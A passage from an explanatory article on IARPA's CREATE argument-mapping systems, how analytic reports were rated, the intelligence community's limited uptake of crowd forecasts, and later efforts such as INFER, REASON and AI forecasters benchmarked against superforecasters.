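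*Co-Arg* illustrates the trees with an invented sect, Hakka, that may have chemical weapons. A source with a good record reports that a member has a chemistry degree. The report is "very likely" to be true (80 to 95 percent), but a chemistry degree makes it only "likely" (55 to 70 percent) that the sect has the expertise. Co-Arg uses the lower of the two probabilities, so the expertise is "likely." It applies the same rule to claims that must all hold. If the sect needs expertise, materials and money, and each is "likely," the combination is also "likely."

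The rule is easy to learn, but taking the lowest figure gives the highest probability that the ordinary rules of probability allow. If three claims at 65 percent each were independent, the chance of all three being true would be only 27 percent. In practice they would not be independent, since a sect with money can buy materials. A Bayesian network such as BARD's would calculate the combined probability from the dependence the analyst had entered.

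| System | Kept from forecasting crowds | Used in place of an average |
|---|---|---|
| SWARM | Individual answers, peer ratings | The top-rated draft, edited by the team |
| BARD | Private first answers, anonymity, peer ratings | A network and report that a facilitator merged or chose |
| TRACE | People working separately, votes on labels (planned) | Each user's own report, with help from others' notes |
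| Co-Arg | Votes on wording, pooled credibility ratings | A separate report from each member, built on a shared sketch |

### Marking an argument

CREATE's researchers could grade reports against an official standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. It lists what a good analytic report should do, such as describe the quality of its sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An office within ODNI turned the list into a rating scale, with most items rated from "poor" to "excellent."

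Marcoci and Burgman's group tested whether different people would give the same report the same mark. They recruited 15 raters who had experience marking essays and who held, or were working toward, a research degree in the humanities. After two hours of training, each rater marked the same 64 reports, which came from trials of SWARM on four invented intelligence problems.

The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between reports. At 1, the raters agree perfectly; at 0, a mark depends entirely on who gave it and on chance. A single rater scored 0.366, which by the usual convention is poor. The average of three raters scored 0.608, and the average of all 15 scored 0.897. A standard formula gives nearly the same results. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has

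*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

which comes to 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. Averaging helps here for the same reason that it helps with forecasts, because one person's quirks partly cancel another's. Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three raters. They also found a cheaper improvement. Dropping the item on charts and other visuals, which raters applied very inconsistently, raised the three-rater figure to 0.759, about as much as doubling the number of raters.

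Averaging does not remove errors that the raters share, and the scale seems to have introduced some. Raters complained that it rewarded headings and neatly separated information even when the content was weak. One described a report that scored very well without addressing the question. Another noticed that a writer who gave a probability and explained it badly could score lower than one who gave no explanation.

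These complaints matter for the software too, because a tool that helps users lay out a report can raise its marks by reminding them to fill in a section, whether or not they have thought any harder. BARD's report template prompted users for the elements listed in official guidance, and the other systems also helped with layout. The Melbourne group's call for volunteers, *help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, proposed a quicker method, the Reasoning Stress Test, in which raters look only for particular kinds of flaw. Its drawback is that a report gets no credit for its strengths.

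### The outside test

The Johns Hopkins laboratory and Good Judgment Inc. ran the test that should have settled which system worked best. They put the four systems on one website with two versions of Google Docs for comparison, one for people working alone and one for teams of 12. The target team size was 24 for SWARM and up to 12 for BARD and Co-Arg. TRACE users worked alone, so at this stage it was hardly a crowd system. The problems were fictional, and in one, participants had to work out which missile system "Manada" was selling to "Sindia."

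ODNI had promised that thousands of volunteers would take part. According to a recruiting notice on Decision Science News, they would spend two to three hours a week on the study for nine weeks, including training. TRACE, SWARM and Google Docs required very little training. BARD and Co-Arg users first had to learn a theory of reasoning, and IARPA capped the training at four hours.

The only detailed account of the test comes from one of the competitors, the Monash team. According to its paper, *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), volunteers got no significant compensation, and so many dropped out of every system that the test ended early without any statistically useful data. Dropout during training was roughly proportional to the training's length. IARPA's page about the program gives no results from the test.

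Even with full attendance, it would have been hard to rank the systems from the test results, because volunteers chose which system to use for each problem after watching short promotional videos made by the developers. If SWARM had performed best, it might have been because better reasoners tended to choose it.

Most ACE teams had also struggled to keep people, but the Good Judgment Project managed it for years with small rewards. There are two plausible reasons why CREATE's task was harder to sustain, though both are inferences that nobody seems to have tested. First, a CREATE report took hours and often involved teammates who were waiting for it, whereas an ACE forecast took a few minutes and a busy person could skip a question. Second, for feedback, CREATE volunteers had to wait for a marker's opinion of an argument about a fictional country, while ACE forecasters could expect a question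 to close every few days and could follow the rest in the news.

Monash's experience fits with this. Its pilot studies lost up to half their participants each week. For its main experiment, the team paid participants, held online seminars and had BARD users work together at fixed times, and weekly losses fell to about 10 percent. Because the team made all these changes at once, the effect of payment alone is unknown.

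Johns Hopkins tried again with shorter "challenges." More than 2,700 people took part in the first series, which had eight challenges, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Love solving puzzles or brain teasers?*, and a second series ran from 14 June to 22 July, apparently in 2019. The laboratory does not appear to have published the results of either series.

### The teams' own tests

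In the remaining experiments, the developers tested their own systems. They reported the results as effect sizes, the difference between two groups' average marks divided by the standard deviation. The usual measure, Cohen's *d*, pools the standard deviations of both groups, but Monash preferred Glass's Δ, which uses only the control group's. IARPA had set target effect sizes for the quality of reasoning of 0.25 in the first phase, 0.5 in the second and 1.0 in the third. The last target was ambitious, because a semester-long university course in argument mapping had, at best, improved students' critical thinking by about 0.6 standard deviations.

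Melbourne's test is the most realistic of them. Van Gelder and colleagues compared reports that groups of professional analysts, the system's intended users, wrote on SWARM with reports they wrote using their organizations' normal methods and tools. The SWARM reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher, which is a large effect. If marks follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91 percent of the others. Hunt Lab is a little more cautious, crediting SWARM with an improvement of more than one standard deviation "in the right conditions."

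Monash's experiment had a cleaner design but set an easier test. It began with 256 people, recruited mostly through the university and social media. The researchers randomly assigned 198 of them to BARD, in 25 teams of six to nine, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, the participants worked on three problems. The first was a textbook exercise on smoking and cancer. The second posed the same difficulty as the swimmer's medicine, in that confirming one cause should lower the probability of another. The third, about a cyberattack, had two pieces of evidence that might share an error, so the second should count for less than it seems to.

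BARD teams did better on all three, with effect sizes of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4. Independent markers graded the reports against a list of correct answers and points that a sound justification should include. They did not know which group had written each report, though BARD's template could have revealed this. The researchers therefore disguised some reports from each group as the other's, and found no sign that the format affected the marks.

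About half the participants had dropped out by the end. If the weaker ones left, the average would have risen in both groups, and there is no obvious reason this would have favored BARD. According to Monash, the dropouts did not worry IARPA because real analysts would also be free to choose whether to use the tool.

A more serious limitation is that the test problems suited the method. All three were about probability, and *Individuals vs. BARD* calls them ideally suited to Bayesian networks. The problem statements also supplied the probabilities, which an analyst working on a real question has to estimate, and a network does not correct bad estimates when it combines them. The researchers also expected BARD's lead to grow as the problems became more complex, but it grew slightly in one case and not at all in the other.

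The experiment also compared groups with individuals. A BARD team had about five active members and could submit the best report any member had written. If five people of ordinary ability each write a report and always pick the best, their entry will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the average report, even without special software. Real teams don't choose that well, but the calculation shows how much of an effect of 1.4 standard deviations could come from simply having more people. Monash thought it highly unlikely that groups using Google Docs would have matched BARD on these problems, but did not test this, partly because it lacked resources and partly because IARPA gave the test a lower priority.

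An earlier Monash experiment is better evidence for the software itself, since it compared individuals with individuals. People using a version of BARD without the group features earned 48 percent of the available marks, and people using Microsoft Word earned 32 percent, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. In the later experiment, BARD teams earned 41 percent and individuals earned 17 percent. BARD's advantage in standard deviations was twice as large as before, even though the teams scored lower than the earlier solo users, mainly because the control group was much weaker. The earlier participants worked in a laboratory and could earn substantial bonuses for good answers, which may have affected their scores as much as any feature of the tool.

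Syracuse's experiments focused more on structure than on crowds. In one, the team recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree on Amazon Mechanical Turk and compared TRACE's flexible tools with unaided reasoning and with a technique that had a fixed order of steps. TRACE users reasoned best. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) had likewise found light structure more effective than rigid structure. In the Mechanical Turk comparison, a few people in the control group could mistakenly comment on the shared source documents, which affected 40 cases.

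George Mason's paper on Co-Arg describes the system but reports no test scores. The other teams' figures don't show which system was best. Each team chose its own problems, participants and comparison group, so the similarity between SWARM's 1.37 and BARD's 1.4 doesn't mean the systems performed equally well.

### Forecast accuracy and the end of the program

The 2015 plan named forecast accuracy as a likely criterion, ahead of the quality of reasoning, but it seems that nobody in CREATE ever measured forecast accuracy. The targets Monash described were for quality of reasoning. George Mason's marking criteria include "accuracy of solution," but on an invented problem that can only mean agreement with the intended answer. Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether a highly rated report is more likely to be right.

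IARPA has not explained the change. One obstacle to measuring accuracy would have been the small number of questions. ACE could average its scores over hundreds of questions, but a crowd that spends a week or two on each report answers only a handful, which would have been too few to show much about which system made people more accurate. Because of the change, CREATE left no evidence on the most interesting question it could have answered after ACE, which was whether better-reasoned reports lead to better forecasts.

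Hunt Lab and the University of Melbourne both say that only SWARM went on to the second phase. Hunt Lab connects the decision with SWARM's test results, but these cannot be the whole explanation if IARPA also had Monash's results, which were well above the first-phase target of 0.25. CREATE then closed early, in February 2020, and IARPA gives no reason.

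## What intelligence agencies and forecasters took from the programs

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, the analysts' market that the Good Judgment Project's algorithm had beaten, ran out of money in 2020, the same year CREATE ended. IARPA and ODNI's office for analytic standards had opened it in 2010 on a classified network, where people with security clearances traded points instead of dollars. About 4,300 of them made some 190,000 forecasts.

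The market never had a permanent owner. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited the market over its lifetime, or one or two a year.

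None of the people interviewed knew of a finished report that used forecasts from ACE-style polls. The agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training course among analysts, but the interviews don't show whether it changed the analysts' work.

### Why analysts ignored the forecasts

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022. All had produced or used intelligence, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers sorted the answers under five possible barriers, and an answer could count toward more than one.

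| Barrier | Interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Using the forecasts did nothing for an analyst's career, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers could not act on a numerical probability |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
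| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

One former user of intelligence tools had thought the market's participants were "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job." Another interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. A third said that most important foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Her objection is the hardest to answer, because publicizing the market's accuracy would not have addressed it.

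With 25 interviews, 60 and 48 percent differ by only three people, so the order of the top three barriers means little. The researchers also found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and mainly wanted to learn how to get future projects past the research stage. The percentages therefore reflect what well-informed and probably sympathetic insiders would fix, which may not be what ended the market.

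The 8 percent for transparency probably understates how much people wanted to see the reasoning. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither the market nor ACE summarized. Samotin and colleagues discuss his remark under lack of interest. Other interviewees, when asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, wanted to know about the method, the forecasters or the evidence. CREATE was meant to supply such explanations, but it had closed more than a year before the interviews began.

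Sixty percent of interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality. Most of those who complained of a lack of interest wanted a senior "champion" who would ask for the forecasts. ACE already had one champion in Matheny. As director of IARPA, he could fund research but had no say over what analysts put in their reports.

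### A second platform, and its move to RAND

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) appears to draw on the same 25 interviews, since some of the quotations match. It adds that the interviewees, on average, saw a 74 percent chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

By then, the National Intelligence Council had decided to try again. Its new project, Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risks (INFER), opened a public site in February 2022. A University of Maryland laboratory ran the site with Cultivate Labs and planned two more platforms for government staff. The first questions dealt with artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change. INFER's documented ties to the earlier programs are its sponsor, which had once looked after the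 old market, and Cultivate Labs, which had been one of HFC's testers.

The public site grew out of Foretell, a forecasting platform at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny, who designed ACE, had founded that center after leaving IARPA and was its director when Foretell started. In 2022 he became head of RAND, the policy research organization, which later took over INFER and now runs it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. He has therefore led two of the three organizations that have hosted the platform, though this doesn't prove that he arranged the move to RAND.

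The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astronomer Greg Laughlin and others founded Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, in 2015, independently of IARPA's programs. Metaculus has since worked with RAND on a student contest of 21 questions on subjects such as coups in Africa and North Korean nuclear tests. According to RAND, the contest rewarded both accurate forecasts and comments that identified what would drive an outcome. The five listed accuracy prizes total $3,853 and the six commentary prizes total $3,800.

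Two people appear on both lists, including the winner on accuracy, but each had only one prizewinning comment. The best commentator, with 13, was not among the top five forecasters. Only university students could win commentary prizes, so some of the best forecasters may not have been eligible. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that explaining well and forecasting well are different skills.

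Britain has a government forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, which uses polls, as ACE did. Within about a year of its launch in 2020, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues present it as a possible model for the United States. Their evidence is mostly about participation, and the American market also had plenty of participants. They don't report how often British officials used the forecasts.

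### Good Judgment Inc. and the published data

Outside government, people from ACE continued to work together at Good Judgment Inc. Warren Hatch, who worked in finance, joined the Good Judgment Project as a volunteer, became a superforecaster in its second year and went on to lead the company. Eva Chen was on a losing ACE team, moved to the project after that team closed and later became the company's chief scientist.

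Good Judgment Inc. sells consulting, training and access to its superforecasters, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*. Anyone can make forecasts on its public site, Good Judgment Open, and the company recruits some of the site's best forecasters as superforecasters. It also offers to find and train good forecasters among a client's staff.

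Clients rarely ask questions that can be scored, so Chen's solution is to write a cluster of narrower ones. A pet shop that wants to know whether cats will overtake dogs in popularity might get separate forecasts on whether dogs will become less popular by a certain date, whether cats will become more popular, and whether polls will show more approval of cats. The owner must then decide what the forecasts imply for the business, and Brier scores don't measure how well she does that.

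Hatch told Popular Science that the forecasts add little where public probabilities already exist, as for oil prices, or where a decision depends on secret information. The second limit matters for a company that hopes to sell to intelligence agencies. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos of Durham University complained that superforecasters are too few and take too long to find. His team ran a smaller contest with 314 people over nine months and found two superforecasters. He concluded that any organization could find its own this way, but two people are little evidence for a claim that broad.

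IARPA (2017) announced the release, through a Harvard archive, of millions of forecasts the project collected during ACE's four years. Researchers with no connection to the company can use these forecasts to check the project's conclusions, including the disputed ones about teams and training.

### SWARM and the Roadmap to Recovery

Rieber, who had managed both ACE and CREATE, told Popular Science that forecasting leaves out much of what intelligence officers need to know, such as whether a country has a nuclear weapons program today, what killed a dictator, or why two countries might go to war. CREATE's tools were meant for such questions, and one of them gained serious users two months after the program ended.

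In April 2020, about 100 researchers from eight leading Australian universities used SWARM, Melbourne's software from the CREATE program, to study how the country might relax its COVID-19 restrictions. According to IARPA, they worked for three weeks and delivered their report, "Roadmap to Recovery", to the health minister and the chief medical officer at the end of the month.

The episode shows that a large group of experts could produce a substantial report on SWARM under pressure. It also suggests that CREATE had trouble keeping volunteers partly because of the work it gave them, since these researchers had a real problem, a deadline and a minister waiting for their advice. But nobody wrote a comparison report without SWARM, and IARPA's account does not cover what the government did with the advice.

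### REASON: comments from software instead of a crowd

Rieber returned to the quality of analysts' arguments with Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON). IARPA briefed bidders on 11 January 2023 and issued the solicitation in March. In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, he explained that he had once trained analysts in structured techniques, and that both he and the analysts had found the methods took more time than they could spare. CREATE had tried to solve this problem by dividing the work among many people, and REASON would instead have software do it.

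Rieber described an analyst who finishes a draft and presses a button for comments. The software shows her a report she had missed that contradicts one of her claims, and she lowers her confidence in that claim. Other comments might identify supporting evidence or a gap in the logic. The analyst can ignore any of them. IARPA compares the idea to a grammar checker, though Rieber conceded that REASON's task was harder because real arguments have no formal rules like those for spelling and grammar.

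REASON kept much of CREATE's approach, according to the solicitation text that HSToday published. It has the same goal of better-argued reports and uses the same official standard, Directive 203. It also allows the software to apply structured techniques automatically. Unlike CREATE, it does not use crowdsourcing. IARPA argued that REASON would have broader uses than the agency's forecasting research, because every analytic report contains evidence and reasoning.

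The two programs also had people in common besides Rieber. Gheorghe Tecuci, who had led George Mason's Co-Arg team, gave a short talk to other bidders, according to IARPA's *REASON* page. IARPA's *REASON Teaming Information* (2023) also lists him among those looking for partners. Jacobs, also listed among ACE's lead contractors, gave a talk too. These records show that both were interested in the work, but they don't show that either won a contract.

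IARPA planned to have independent testers run several cycles in each phase, with about 20 problems per cycle, each consisting of a question and a draft report, according to GovConWire's *IARPA, Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* (2023). Testing software avoids CREATE's difficulty with participants dropping out after a week. But someone still has to decide whether the comments improved a report, and CREATE's raters had often disagreed about how good a report was.

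REASON has no published findings to compare with CREATE's. IARPA's page lists no funded teams or results and doesn't show whether the program is still active in 2026. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) promised nearly four years of investment. If work began in late 2023, the program would run into 2027, but CREATE and HFC both ended earlier than IARPA had planned.

In January 2023, Rieber said that software of this kind did not exist and that AI-written intelligence reports were "still a long way off." At a conference described in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the CIA's deputy director announced that the agency had since produced its first AI-assisted report, but he did not connect it with REASON.

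*GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that lets people and language models lay out an argument together. In one example, an analyst compares two judgments about the supply of rare-earth magnets, using five public reports and a table that marks how each piece of evidence bears on each judgment. The evidence doesn't favor either judgment, much as the aluminum alloy in Rieber's old example fitted both rockets and centrifuges. The tool closely resembles CREATE's work, but no link between them is documented. The developers tested it with worked examples and experts' opinions, which don't establish whether people reason better with it.

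### Superforecasters as the yardstick for AI

In forecasting, AI systems have moved from helping the crowd to competing with it. Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers created ForecastBench. ForecastBench is therefore connected to ACE through both Tetlock and the idea of the superforecaster.

ForecastBench takes questions from public prediction markets and from datasets that track events, then compares AI systems' answers with those of two groups of people. In the original set of 498 questions, an average of 49 members of the public and eight superforecasters answered each question, and each group's median answer served as its forecast. The superforecasters' median is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster because taking a median reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Taking a median is also simpler than the method that won ACE.

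*AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025 by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives these scores. They use the Brier convention in which a fifty-fifty forecast scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Original set, 498 questions | August 2025 set, 602 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Public, median | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.111 | 0.115 |
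| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.110 |

The system's lead over the superforecasters is too small to be statistically meaningful. The result is important because the system performed about as well as they did, whereas earlier AI systems had been clearly worse.

Several of its steps resemble what the human teams did. Multiple AI agents search the news separately, and each writes a forecast with its reasons. A supervising agent then looks for points on which they disagree and searches for facts that might settle them. The developers found that this worked better than simply asking a model to read all the forecasts and weigh them up, which gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average.

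The last step, which pushes the system's forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent, comes directly from research by members of the Good Judgment Project. The developers cite a 2014 paper on the method by Jonathan Baron and colleagues. They give the example of a model's forecast of 60 percent when the true chance is 85. Correcting this with the odds formula from ACE would take an exponent of about 4.3, much higher than the roughly 2.6 implied by ACE's example. Members of a crowd hedge because each has only part of the relevant information, whereas the developers suspect that language models' forecasts are too cautious because of the human feedback used in training.

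Most of the test questions had already closed when the system answered them, so the developers had to hide later news from it. They estimate that 1.65 percent of search results still gave something away. On the 76 questions taken from prediction markets, it scored 0.075 when it could see the market price and 0.085 when it couldn't, compared with 0.074 for the superforecasters. It therefore needed the judgments of human traders to draw level on those questions. (The superforecasters could presumably look up the prices too.)

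The developers' harder test consisted of 322 market questions, each asked at five dates. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, but a blend of the two did better than the market alone. HFC was meant to produce this kind of gain from combining people and machines, although the AIA system has no documented staff, data or software in common with it. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of such combinations, finds that they often improve accuracy but that researchers still know too little about when people should trust the machine. The same problem had appeared in SAGE in 2019, when only skilled forecasters gained from seeing a model's prediction.

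The tie with the superforecasters shows that AI had caught up with them by November 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the tie is probably a poor measure of the best systems at the end of 2026.
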